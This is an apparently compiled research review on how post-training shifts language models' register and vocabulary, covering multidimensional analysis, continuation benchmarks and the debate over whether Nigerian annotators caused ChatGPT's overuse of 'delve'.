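Factor analysis keeps patterns that many features share across many texts. Register produces such patterns on a large scale because a conversation differs from a journal article in pronouns, verbs, nouns, sentence length and much else. A dialect often differs from its neighbours in a few constructions that most texts never use. Evert, Neumann and colleagues (2025) state in their conference slides, *Finding structure in multivariate data*, that factor analysis without labels "cannot detect fine-grained patterns", and give language variety and the speaker's sex as examples.

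Some dialect features are removed before the analysis starts. By default, the CMU TextStat software removes any feature whose correlation with every other feature is below 0.20. Xiao dropped some features because they were infrequent. Both decisions make sense in a study of register, but a rare construction that occurs independently of other features is the kind that would help identify a community.

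The analysis doesn't count other dialect features at all. For example, an Irish speaker might say "I'm after posting your letter" to mean "I've just posted your letter." A tagger designed for general English counts the contraction and the first-person pronoun in both sentences but has no category for the Irish construction, so the part that marks the speaker as Irish adds nothing distinctive to the score.

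Even when a national difference shows up in a factor score, adding features together can hide its source. Hong Kong conversations have a negative score on Xiao's Factor 3, which mostly reflects talk about time, place and movement, while conversations from the other four countries score higher. Xiao checked the individual features and found that Hong Kong speakers used the particles of phrasal verbs, such as "up" in "pick up", less than half as often as British speakers. That finding is specific and testable, while the Factor 3 score alone would have suggested a vaguer difference in how people present events.

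Bohmann explains that research in Biber's tradition treats the situation as the basic cause of linguistic variation. On this view, people use more pronouns in conversation because they are face to face, and more nominalisations in academic prose because they have to pack in information. Biber and Edward Finegan even proposed that dialect differences derive from register differences. Because the method was designed around situations, its weakness at separating national varieties is poor evidence that those varieties are nearly identical. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) cites classification studies that used other features and found clear differences between varieties, for example in how far speakers rely on separate grammatical words rather than word endings.

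### Methods built to identify people

Computational linguists have developed other methods specifically to find out who wrote a text. Native-language identification guesses a writer's first language from their English, and author profiling estimates traits such as age, sex or country. Both usually use a classifier trained on texts whose authors' backgrounds are known. The classifier can use any word, spelling or grammatical pattern that helps, without having to combine features into dimensions that a linguist can interpret.

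These methods can be very accurate on familiar material. In the first shared competition in native-language identification, which Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill reported in 2013, teams sorted essays from an English test by which of 11 first languages the writer spoke. The best system was right about 84% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. At the 2017 author-profiling competition of PAN, a long-running series of text forensics contests, the best systems used 100 tweets per person to identify which of six countries an English-language Twitter user came from, and were right about 90% of the time. However, Twitter users mention local places, teams and politicians, and a classifier will use those names as readily as dialect features.

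Accuracy falls when the new texts differ from the training texts. In a separate track of the 2013 competition, teams could train only on other collections of learners' English, and the best accuracy was below 60%. Part of the drop was probably due to a shortage of suitable texts for some of the languages, but a change of topic and task would lower accuracy even without that shortage. Argamon notes that a difference in register between training and test data often affects even basic tools such as part-of-speech taggers. For a classifier trained on exam essays and applied to a chatbot's answers, the difference would be bigger than it was for the teams in 2013.

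Systems in that competition confused Hindi and Telugu speakers more than almost any other pair, though the two languages belong to unrelated families. Speakers of both live in the same country and learn English in similar schools, so the classifiers were probably detecting, in part, Indian English. This would be useful in a study of annotators, where the question is usually about their country rather than their mother tongue.

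Biber's features carry a good deal of information about individual writers when a classifier uses them separately. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fast tagger for 96 such features and tests it on a 2020 PAN task, which asks whether the same person wrote two pieces of fan fiction. Fan fiction writers often change their style to suit the fictional world, so a system can't rely on subject matter. With the 96 features, a standard classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines the share of true matches a system finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right.) Random guessing scored 0.50, and a neural network trained on 42,000 pairs of texts scored 0.78. Matching two texts by one person is different from identifying a writer's country, but the result suggests that much of the identifying information is in the feature counts and is lost when a researcher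 reduces them to six scores.

A more basic obstacle arises with models because these methods all learn from text that people wrote themselves, and annotators who only compare answers write none. The data therefore contain none of the annotators' misspellings or missing articles, which help identify a writer's first language. A classifier trained on Indian writers' essays may not recognise Indian annotators' choices.

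### When communities make the same situation more formal

Despite this scepticism about MDA, a register score does carry information about a community if communities differ in how formal they are in the same situation. For example, a business letter may be brisk in one country and formal in another. An annotator used to formal letters might find a brisk one rude and reject it, and that preference would appear in the tuned model as a change of register.

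Xiao's results give this reply some support. Indian texts are the least interactive and most elaborate of the five varieties in nearly every register. Xiao illustrates the contrast with two letters from the corpora, an Indian one that opens with "I deem it to be privileged to communicate to you" and a British one that opens with "I am writing to you personally". Xiao chose the pair to make the difference obvious, so it isn't typical of the average difference. *An exploratory investigation of functional variation in South Asian online Englishes* reports a similar pattern online, where South Asian texts in interactive registers generally had more nominal and informational features than texts in the two reference varieties.

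Some registers show national differences more than others. *Genre coherence and distinctiveness in the International Corpus of English* (Bohmann, 2022) used ten dimensions derived from 276 features to measure how much texts from ten national corpora overlap within each category. Varieties differed relatively strongly in letters, news reports, instructions, persuasive writing and student writing. They differed moderately in fiction and private conversation, and less in academic prose, popular informational writing, public dialogue and monologues. Frenken and colleagues put more emphasis than Bohmann on differences in informal speech, so the exact order of the registers is unsettled.

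Bohmann's list can help researchers choose prompts for testing a language model. They will learn little from asking it to explain photosynthesis, because that calls for popular informational writing, where the national varieties are most alike. Requests to draft a letter of complaint, argue for a new bus route or give instructions for repairing a bicycle are more useful because they call for registers where the varieties differ. Researchers could test a reward model the same way by giving it two versions of a letter that differ only in how ceremonious they are.

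The reply still leaves two possible explanations. If tuning makes a model's letters more nominal and elaborate, the annotators may have come from a community that likes such letters, or the developer may have told annotators everywhere to prefer a professional tone. Comparing registers can help separate the two. A general instruction should affect academic explanations as well as letters, while a national habit should show most in registers where that country's writing differs from other countries'. Indian English is a hard case because it is elaborate in nearly all registers, so its influence would look much like the effect of an instruction. On Xiao's Factor 1, the Englishes of Hong Kong, Singapore and the Philippines are so similar that even a clear match with one would also fit the other two.

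## How register changes between base and tuned models

Multidimensional analysis (MDA) can show whether post-training changed a model's register, though it is poor at identifying a writer's country. The claim that register changed is the easiest to test of the three claims about annotators. Milička and colleagues tested it on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, scoring the models' texts on Biber's six dimensions and comparing them with human-written texts.

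### The continuation test

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, took their human texts from BE21, a collection of 500 samples of recent British English that range from news reports to romance fiction. They gave a model the first 500 words of each sample, let it continue, and compared the result with the roughly 1,500 words that the author had written next. A model that can keep to the register of a detective story should score about the same as the real continuation.

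Base models continued the text. Tuned models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers added an instruction to continue "in the same manner and style" for at least five thousand words. The test therefore measures how well a model imitates a register it has just seen. The register of an ordinary chatbot answer could be further from human writing than these continuations are.

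For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the model's score from the human continuation's score and averaged the differences over all the texts. Human texts also change as they go along, and some dimensions are steadier than others. To put the dimensions on a common scale, the researchers divided each average by a figure from the human texts alone:

b = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

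A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average, and it shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 9 points on Dimension 1 (an invented figure). Over 500 texts, the standard error is 9/√500, or about 0.4. A model whose continuations score 4 points below the human ones on average then gets a b of about 10, even though 4 points is less than half of that standard deviation. The strongest colours in the benchmark's chart stand for 50 standard errors, which is about 2.2 standard deviations with 500 texts. A large b is therefore very good evidence that a model's average has moved, but much weaker evidence that any one of its texts would look odd.

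To rank the models, the researchers squared the six b values, added them up and took the square root.

### The drift in English

Most models moved towards informational prose on Dimension 1, explicit reference on Dimension 3 and concrete content on Dimension 5. The shift on Dimension 3 was the most consistent. A person might write "She left it there yesterday", while a version with more explicit reference would be "She left the parcel, which had arrived on Tuesday, on the kitchen table." Storytelling (Dimension 2) and detail added while speaking (Dimension 6) changed little.

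The models moved away from academic prose on Dimension 5, so the changes in register can't all be described as a drift towards it. Academic and technical texts score high on this dimension because they use many passives and linking words such as "however". In one of the study's examples, the original text is a memoir about the word "hope", which the author used "almost like an apology in advance". The base version of Llama 3.1 continued in the same hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and used many adjectives.

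The base model Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. Its total shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human samples. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did well, especially on Dimension 3, although it shifted significantly on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4. Its training data end in June 2021, before chatbot prose had spread across the web. Llama's data run to December 2023 and may well contain chatbot prose. Since Llama still did better, chatbot prose in the training data doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drift.

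The evidence that tuning caused the register shift is more limited than the number of models suggests. Llama 3.1 405B is the only model the study includes both before and after post-training. Milička and colleagues note in their description of the corpus that OpenAI had already tuned the completion-mode GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, so it doesn't serve as a second base model. The tuned Llama also failed completely on some texts, whose scores cluster around −30 on Dimension 1 regardless of the original. Repetitive continuations would produce such a cluster, and they would enlarge the average shift without revealing much about style. The instruction may also have contributed to the shift, since only the tuned models received it.

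A second study with nearly the same design had similar results. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) had models continue 500-word human openings for another 500 words and counted 66 of Biber's features. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the results. Tuned models used present participial clauses ("Closing the door, she sighed") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama base models imitated human text better than their tuned versions did. A classifier that had to identify whether a text came from a person or from one of six models, and which one, was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

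In the reading notes *LLM style*, Alex Reinhart adds that the denser, more academic style appeared even when the opening came from fiction or a television script. Reinhart also describes a 2026 study by Ming, Hernandez and Juzek in which base and tuned models completed medical abstracts. In most model families, the tuned versions used more words of Romance origin, which tend to be more formal in English. This change in vocabulary is consistent with the change in grammar.

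Some comparisons of base and tuned models also reflect differences in the models' age. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared older base models with newer tuned ones and found less variety of vocabulary and grammar in the newer group. The two groups differ in pretraining data as well as tuning, so a matched pair like Llama's is better evidence of tuning's effect.

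### System prompts, temperature and Czech

A system prompt is an instruction that a chatbot's operator places ahead of the user's messages. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo twice, once with their short instruction and once with a leaked copy of OpenAI's long system prompt for ChatGPT. The long prompt shifted the scores in all genres by a large and fairly similar amount. GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long prompt resembled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o more than it resembled itself with the short instruction.

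No training took place between the two runs, so the same annotators and reward model were behind both. (The researchers did change the order of the prompt, putting the request to continue after the text when they used the long version.) Anyone who compares two companies' chatbots through their public websites is therefore comparing system prompts as well as models, and could mistake an effect of the prompts for a difference between annotator pools.

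Much shorter instructions can also change a stylistic habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines the "not X, but Y" figure that many readers associate with chatbots. In an Italian test, a one-line instruction reduced its frequency by half to nearly three-quarters.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, mattered less. At 0 a model always picks the most probable next word, and at 1 it samples words according to its own probabilities. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect on the dimensions, and the same model usually scored similarly at different temperatures. But GPT-3.5 in completion mode did very well at 1 and came second to last at 0, so testing at only one temperature can still mislead.

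The researchers repeated the experiment with 676 Czech texts and eight dimensions designed for Czech, and found much larger shifts. The best performer, Claude 3 Opus, had a total score of nearly 40, and even the worst models in English scored barely higher than that. The scoring method accounts for part of the gap. Adding up eight dimensions instead of six raises the total, and having more texts shrinks the standard error, so the same drift would score about a third higher in Czech. That increase is far too small to explain the whole gap.

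Milička and colleagues attribute the difference to the small share of Czech in the training data. Their results can't separate the effect of scarce Czech data from the effect of tuning, because neither Llama nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech. The Czech shifts therefore don't show what annotators preferred, since a weak command of Czech would be enough to explain them.

### Why Claude did not stand apart

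Milička and colleagues included Claude partly because, by their account, Anthropic aligned it using AI feedback guided by written principles, while OpenAI relied on human feedback. If annotators' choices had caused the shared drift, Claude should have drifted less. The researchers grouped the models by how similar their shifts were. All the Claude models fell in one main cluster, but they were mixed with GPT and Gemini models in no obvious order. Models from the same company usually didn't group together.

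Annotators also chose between outputs for Claude 3, so the study compares two mixtures of human and AI feedback in unknown proportions. This weakens its evidence against human feedback.

The result is harder to explain by annotator population. If each company's annotators had strongly shaped its models' register, and the companies had drawn them from communities with different tastes, each company's models should have drifted in their own direction. Instead, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both made by OpenAI, clustered together at a temperature of 1 but fell into different main clusters at 0. The companies could have hired similar annotators, perhaps through the same suppliers, which would explain the common drift. But every company also wants clear, informative answers, and that would explain it too.

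Six averages may also be too coarse to distinguish one company's models from another's. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven tuned open models on all 67 of Biber's features, one register at a time, and found that models of the same family did tend to resemble each other. They couldn't tell whether the resemblance came from the training data, the alignment method or some technical choice such as the pretraining loss.

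Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show more directly where models are alike. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended questions and measured the differences in 25 ways. For each measure they calculated

N = (random difference − difference between models) / (random difference − difference within a model)

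The random difference comes from pairs of answers drawn from all the questions and models. N is 1 when two models' answers to a question are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 when they are no more alike than a random pair.

| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.72 |
| Mix of function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.70 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.33 |
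| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

Most of Biber's features are grammatical, so MDA mainly measures an area where models are relatively alike. They differ mostly in their wording and in how they begin and end answers. A linguist looking for traces of different annotator pools would do better to study those habits, although a company's own instructions could also produce a distinctive greeting.

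Models share a style, but in some ways they are becoming less alike. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Differences in closings grew by 169%, while the models became more alike in their use of lists. In Scientific American, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka likewise describes chatbots as having separate idiolects, or individual habits of speech.

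Many of these differences arise before preference tuning. Qiu and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that differences in openings, closings and formatting became pronounced during SFT. DPO then made the two models' answers more similar in meaning and wording, but by the end of training their openings and closings had moved further apart. This pattern may not be general, since both models come from one developer, but it makes the example answers used in SFT a strong candidate for the source of a model's characteristic greeting.

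### Conversation written from a description

Nieth and colleagues object to the continuation test because 500 words of human text already contain the patterns the model has to reproduce. They think it mainly tests pretraining. In their own experiment, the models received only a description. For a conversation, this included the speakers' ages and occupations, how they knew each other and what they talked about. The other four registers were introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news reports.

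They compared whole collections of texts instead of averages. A formula gives every pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1, based on the 67 feature counts, and the distance between the collections is

average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

With invented averages of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.38, the distance is 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.10. Two samples of 600 human texts from one register rarely differ by more than about 0.0025. The distance also increases when a model's texts are too much like one another, even if their averages match those of human texts, because the similarity among the model's own texts is then too high.

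Every model was further from the human texts than that limit in every register. The gap was particularly large in conversation, where all seven models' language was less involved than human speech. The models overused nominalisations and present participial clauses in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in short stories. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually narrowed the gap only a little. Rewording the conversation prompt in four ways changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

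One weakness of the conversation result is that it compares dialogue written by models with transcripts of recorded human speech. People writing dialogue also leave out most of the false starts and half-finished remarks of real speech, so a playwright given the same descriptions might also have scored as less involved than the recordings. The researchers also began each model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer", or "Sure" in one of the reworded versions. Since a system prompt changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's register so much, these openings may have pulled the models towards the register of a helpful assistant before the dialogue began.

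Nieth and colleagues didn't test base models, because those tend not to follow instructions, so their experiment can't show what tuning changed. They do suggest that tuning matters. Apertus, a Swiss open model tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing in every register except conversation than Llama 3.3, which was tuned on more than 10 million. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that tuning made the difference.

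### Moving a register without annotators' choices

Training on example text alone can change a model's register. *LLM style* describes a 2025 study by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, who found systematic differences in Biber's features between human-written and machine-written tweets. Fine-tuning the models on real tweets, without any preference comparisons, greatly reduced the differences. The polished example answers in an SFT dataset can presumably shift a model towards informational prose in the same way.

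Automatic rewards can have a similar effect. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small tuned model to turn structured records of events into English sentences, with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for length. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as one with an optional "that" and one without. Even the smallest penalty they tried produced an almost total preference for leaving "that" out when nothing held the model near its starting point. The model also began to drop "that" from phrases such as "sure that", which were not in the training. The effect appeared in only one of the four unrelated constructions they tested.

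The pressure to compress is a poor explanation for the drift in GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Clark and colleagues note that human feedback tends to reward longer answers. They connect the pressure to compress with the newer practice of training on problems that a program can check, which makes it more relevant to recent models. In the Olmo family, rare word combinations became more frequent from the base model to the tuned one, and again in the reasoning model. A linguist who finds dense grammar in a 2026 model has to consider a length penalty before attributing the grammar to anyone's preferences.

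The continuation test uses only British texts for English, which is its main limitation for identifying national origin. It shows that tuned models move away from British writing, but it includes no writing from other countries that they might be moving towards. We therefore can't tell from a shift towards informational prose alone whether the cause is a national taste, a developer's instruction or a large set of formal example answers.

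Researchers could give a base model and its tuned version the openings of texts from several countries, in the same registers, and compare each continuation with what the author wrote next. If tuning shifted the continuations of Indian letters less than those of British ones, the model would have acquired a leaning that a general instruction doesn't easily explain. Researchers would still need versions of the model from before and after preference tuning to find out whether the leaning came from annotators' choices or from the example answers.

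## The word "delve" and the Nigerian English explanation

An unusual word might be a better clue to where annotators lived than a general shift towards formal prose, which could come from annotators in many countries or from a developer's instructions. The most debated example is "delve". In April 2024 Alex Hern proposed in the Guardian that ChatGPT used it so much because of annotators in countries like Nigeria. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have since published two studies of such words. Their results are good evidence that tuned models use these words more than base models do, weak evidence that annotators prefer them, and no evidence that Nigerian English is the reason.

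### Hern's theory

As Willison summarises the theory, companies like OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary, so annotators there may vote for answers that sound right to them, and a model trained on their votes will use more of their words.

An argument on X that month made the idea persuasive. The investor Paul Graham wrote about an unsolicited email proposing a project, and took its use of "delve" as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to the Nigerian news site TheCable, Graham added that people use such words only in writing, when they want to sound clever. Many Nigerians objected that the word was ordinary to them.

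The strongest version of the theory works even if Nigerians were a minority of the annotators and liked "delve" only a little more than other words, because preference tuning can turn a small preference into a large change in how often a model uses a word. The theory also offers a reason why ChatGPT overused "delve" in particular, rather than equally formal words such as "explore" or "examine".

But the argument on X didn't produce any counts of how often Nigerians use "delve". People can find a word ordinary without using it more than others do, and the Nigerians who replied to Graham had a reason to defend it.

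Some versions of the explanation don't involve annotators. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) quotes one in which models train on nearly the whole internet, so some regional usages become general. If that were right, a base model would overuse "delve" before any annotator had compared two answers.

### Twenty-one overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They compared each word's frequency in 2020 and in early 2024 and found about 7,300 significant increases. They then went down the list from the largest increase, removing words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise was unexplained.

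They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 to summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and to write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had. Eleven of them are forms of "delve", "underscore", "showcase" and "surpass". The others are "intricate", "intricacies", "realm", "boasts", "garnered", "groundbreaking", "advancements", "aligns", "comprehending" and "emphasizing". This step removed words that had become more common for other reasons. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common in PubMed, but ChatGPT doesn't overuse it.

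The researchers later repeated the exercise with the newer GPT-4o mini. The table shows uses per million words, with the different forms of "delve" and "underscore" counted together.

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve (four forms) | 1.0 | 28 | 218 | 42 |
| underscore (three forms) | 15 | 99 | 89 | 2,728 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44 | 163 | 316 |
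| emphasizing | 8.3 | 41 | 138 | 368 |
| boasts | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

"Delve" was still uncommon in 2024. Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* counts 5,526 PubMed citations for it that year, against 108,616 for "explore". Scientists' vocabulary also changes without AI, and "explore" has been gaining on "investigate" for 25 years.

"Delve" became 80% less common from ChatGPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, while "underscore" became about 30 times as common. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that annotators may have reacted to the overuse, or that their own method may have produced the difference. National dialects don't change that fast, so anyone who attributes "delve" to Nigerian annotators has to explain "underscore" another way or show that Nigerians favour that word too.

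### Counting "delve" in national corpora

To see whether ChatGPT was just reproducing its training text, the researchers checked how often the 21 words appear in scientific abstracts, Wikipedia and a large collection of mostly news text. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delve" at least 26 times as often as any of these sources. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the model trained on, but the result makes it less likely that its word choices came from the training text alone, without any influence from annotators.

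The researchers then counted the words in the International Corpus of English (ICE) and didn't find them especially common in any national variety. They concluded that this first analysis doesn't support Hern's theory.

That result is weak evidence because ICE is so small. The news collection has about 4.4 uses of "delve" per million words, counting all four forms. At that rate, a typical national corpus of a million words would have four or five, and a country that used the word twice as often would have about nine. But a country that used it at the ordinary rate would still reach nine by chance about 4% of the time, and among ten such countries, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would. A doubling would therefore be very hard to tell from chance. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as common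 in ICE's Nigerian writing as in a large American sample, but the Nigerian figure is based on only five uses.

*CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* describes a larger corpus, GloWbE, which has 1.9 billion words of web text from 20 English-speaking countries, about 100 times as many as ICE. If "delve" were as common in both as in the news collection, GloWbE would contain about 8,000 uses and all of ICE about 70.

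GloWbE also contains evidence that Nigerians don't always write formally. The informal construction "and I was like" occurs 1.34 times per million words in its Nigerian text, compared with 1.10 in Australian and 0.77 in New Zealand text.

Researchers who test the theory this way need text from before ChatGPT. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes evidence that "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. A high count of "delve" in recent Nigerian text might therefore be a result of ChatGPT's habits rather than their cause.

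### Llama with and without post-training

Outsiders cannot examine ChatGPT as it was before tuning, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2, whose base and tuned versions are both published. They gave both versions the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones and measured per-word entropy, which is how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words. Tuning lowered entropy for both sets of abstracts, but more for ChatGPT's. The same happened with two later versions of Llama.

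| Model | Drop for human abstracts | Drop for ChatGPT's abstracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.565 | 0.747 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.688 | 0.763 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.123 | 0.185 | 0.062 |

The researchers infer that something in post-training contributes to the overuse, since the two versions of Llama share an architecture. They acknowledge that other features of ChatGPT's prose could produce the same result, and those features must account for most of it. The 21 words make up only about one word in 900 of ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts. For them to create an average difference of 0.182 by themselves, each occurrence would have to contribute about 165, more than ten times the highest entropy Llama 2 can have for one prediction. The test therefore shows that Llama's tuning made ChatGPT-like prose in general more predictable to it, but provides little evidence about "delve".

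The second study, from 2025, is much more direct because it counts words. Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. Each version produced more than two million words. "Underscore" went from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 125 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of those more than the human authors had. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by AI, 28 were on the list. A few entries are accidents, such as "radar", which is there because several abstracts were about radar and the tuned version stayed on topic better.

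This is strong evidence that post-training changed the model's vocabulary, but it doesn't show that annotators' choices caused the change. The tuned Llama had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and safety training. The researchers consider preference tuning the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other stages lead to overused words.

Such evidence now exists for at least one word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then asked successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI published after each stage of training. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. The model gave that answer 14% of the time after SFT, 7% after direct preference optimization (DPO), and 2% after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore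 introduced the word, and preference tuning made it less frequent. Choosing one word on request is different from writing an abstract, and two smaller models never answered "serendipity" at any stage. Still, someone who compared only the base and final versions could have credited annotators with a word that came from the example answers.

Later papers disagree about how much the two studies prove. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* takes them as evidence that the overuse comes from learning from human feedback, while Boggia stresses that the first study left the question open.

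### A test with 201 people in India

To find out whether people prefer the words, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants chose between two abstracts of the same paper, both written by ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers told ChatGPT to use words from the list of 21 in one abstract and avoid them in the other. Each participant saw five of these pairs, mixed with ten distractor pairs in which neither abstract contained the words.

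Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). Many abstracts opened with a phrase like "This study delves into", so the researchers also analysed those pairs separately. Participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time when the other version had "delve" in its first sentence, and 48% of the time in the remaining pairs. Only the first figure differed significantly from the distractors.

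The researchers suspect that participants had heard about "delve" and become wary of it. That would be a problem for any later experiment, because people today may dislike a word that similar people would have rewarded in 2022, when the annotators who helped tune ChatGPT had no reason to think it came from a machine.

The test had other weaknesses. About 40% of the ratings were unusable, which left roughly 20 per pair. Telling ChatGPT to use particular words also made some of the abstracts worse. In one on spinal injuries, the findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending" recovery. A reader could reject that sentence for being clumsy, whatever they thought of the individual words.

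### A test with 400 people, mostly in Africa

In the second experiment, Juzek and Ward let the vocabulary vary naturally instead of forcing words into the text. GPT-4o reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and the tuned Llama wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. The researchers kept only those of 90 to 110 words. Because of the backlash against the original 21 words, they also removed every abstract that contained any of them, so the experiment did not test "delve" itself.

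They gave each remaining abstract a score based on the words that tuning had made more common in Llama:

score of a word = percentage increase from the base to the tuned version / 1,000

score of an abstract = sum of the scores of all its words

"Revolutionize" rose by 1,160% and scores 1.16, while "of" rose by 2% and scores 0.002. For each topic, the researchers paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, though they were almost the same length.

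The 400 participants came from developing countries where English is an official language or widely spoken. Nine-tenths were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia. Each judged 20 pairs, plus some that tested attention and English. The researchers excluded 187 people, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 failed the attention checks, 18 repeatedly answered too fast and 11 completed too few pairs. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time.

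### How a slight preference could become a habit

Preference tuning can magnify a preference as small as 52.4%, which amounts to fewer than five extra votes in every hundred. The gap between the two abstracts' reward scores is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. Tuning multiplies the starting odds between them by exp(gap/β), where β is the penalty strength. With β at 0.1, this is exp(0.96), or about 2.6. With β at 0.05, it is about 6.8.

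The table shows the result if the starting model was equally likely to write either abstract. It also separates the pairs in which the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced".

| Pairs | Share of participants choosing the high-scoring abstract | Tuned model's share, β = 0.1 | Tuned model's share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4% | 72% | 87% |
| Without "nuanced" | 54.5% | 86% | 97% |
| With "nuanced" | 46.6% | 20% | 6% |

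These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate what happened to any real model. The researchers picked pairs with extreme differences in vocabulary, while the answers in a real comparison also differ in accuracy, length and much else. A reward model might also fail to learn such a weak preference from noisy data. But the calculation does show that a model could come to use "delve" so much without annotators being very fond of it, which answers one objection to Hern's theory.

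If annotators from any country, including the US, chose the high-scoring abstracts 52.4% of the time, tuning on their choices would have the same effect.

### How strong the evidence is

The result for "nuanced" fits poorly with the theory that human feedback caused the overuse. Its use had increased more than that of any other word in the study, by a factor of about 84 from the base Llama to the tuned one, yet participants tended to reject abstracts that contained it. Tuning on their choices would have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that it may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had in the first study. Another possibility is that the overuse came from SFT, in which case no annotator had to prefer the word.

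"Nuanced" alone adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract. It scores this high because the base model used it only about once in more than two million words. A second use would have roughly halved the word's score. The two averages in the table imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Those pairs had the largest score gaps, so participants' preference did not grow with the score as the theory predicts.

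The statistical support is also weaker than it first appears. In the researchers' main analysis, a chi-square test, 52.4% differs significantly from 50% (p < 0.01). But the test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, even though about 210 people supplied them and each of the 30 pairs received about 135. If one abstract in a few of the pairs was better for some unrelated reason, that would affect hundreds of ratings.

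To allow for differences between people and between pairs, the researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model. It put the average preference at 0.524 with a z value of 33.2, which looks overwhelming. That z value, however, tests whether the preference differs from 0, meaning that nobody ever chose the high-scoring abstract. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, or random choice. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the distance from chance is

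(0.524 − 0.5) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

If there were no preference, a z value of 1.5 or more in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5%. With β at 0.1, tuning could therefore multiply the odds by 0.8 to 9.

The preference also varied between pairs, with an estimated standard deviation of about eight percentage points, more than three times the average preference. If the preferences follow a bell curve, participants would favour the low-scoring abstract in nearly four pairs out of ten. The experiment therefore makes a preference for these words plausible but doesn't establish it.

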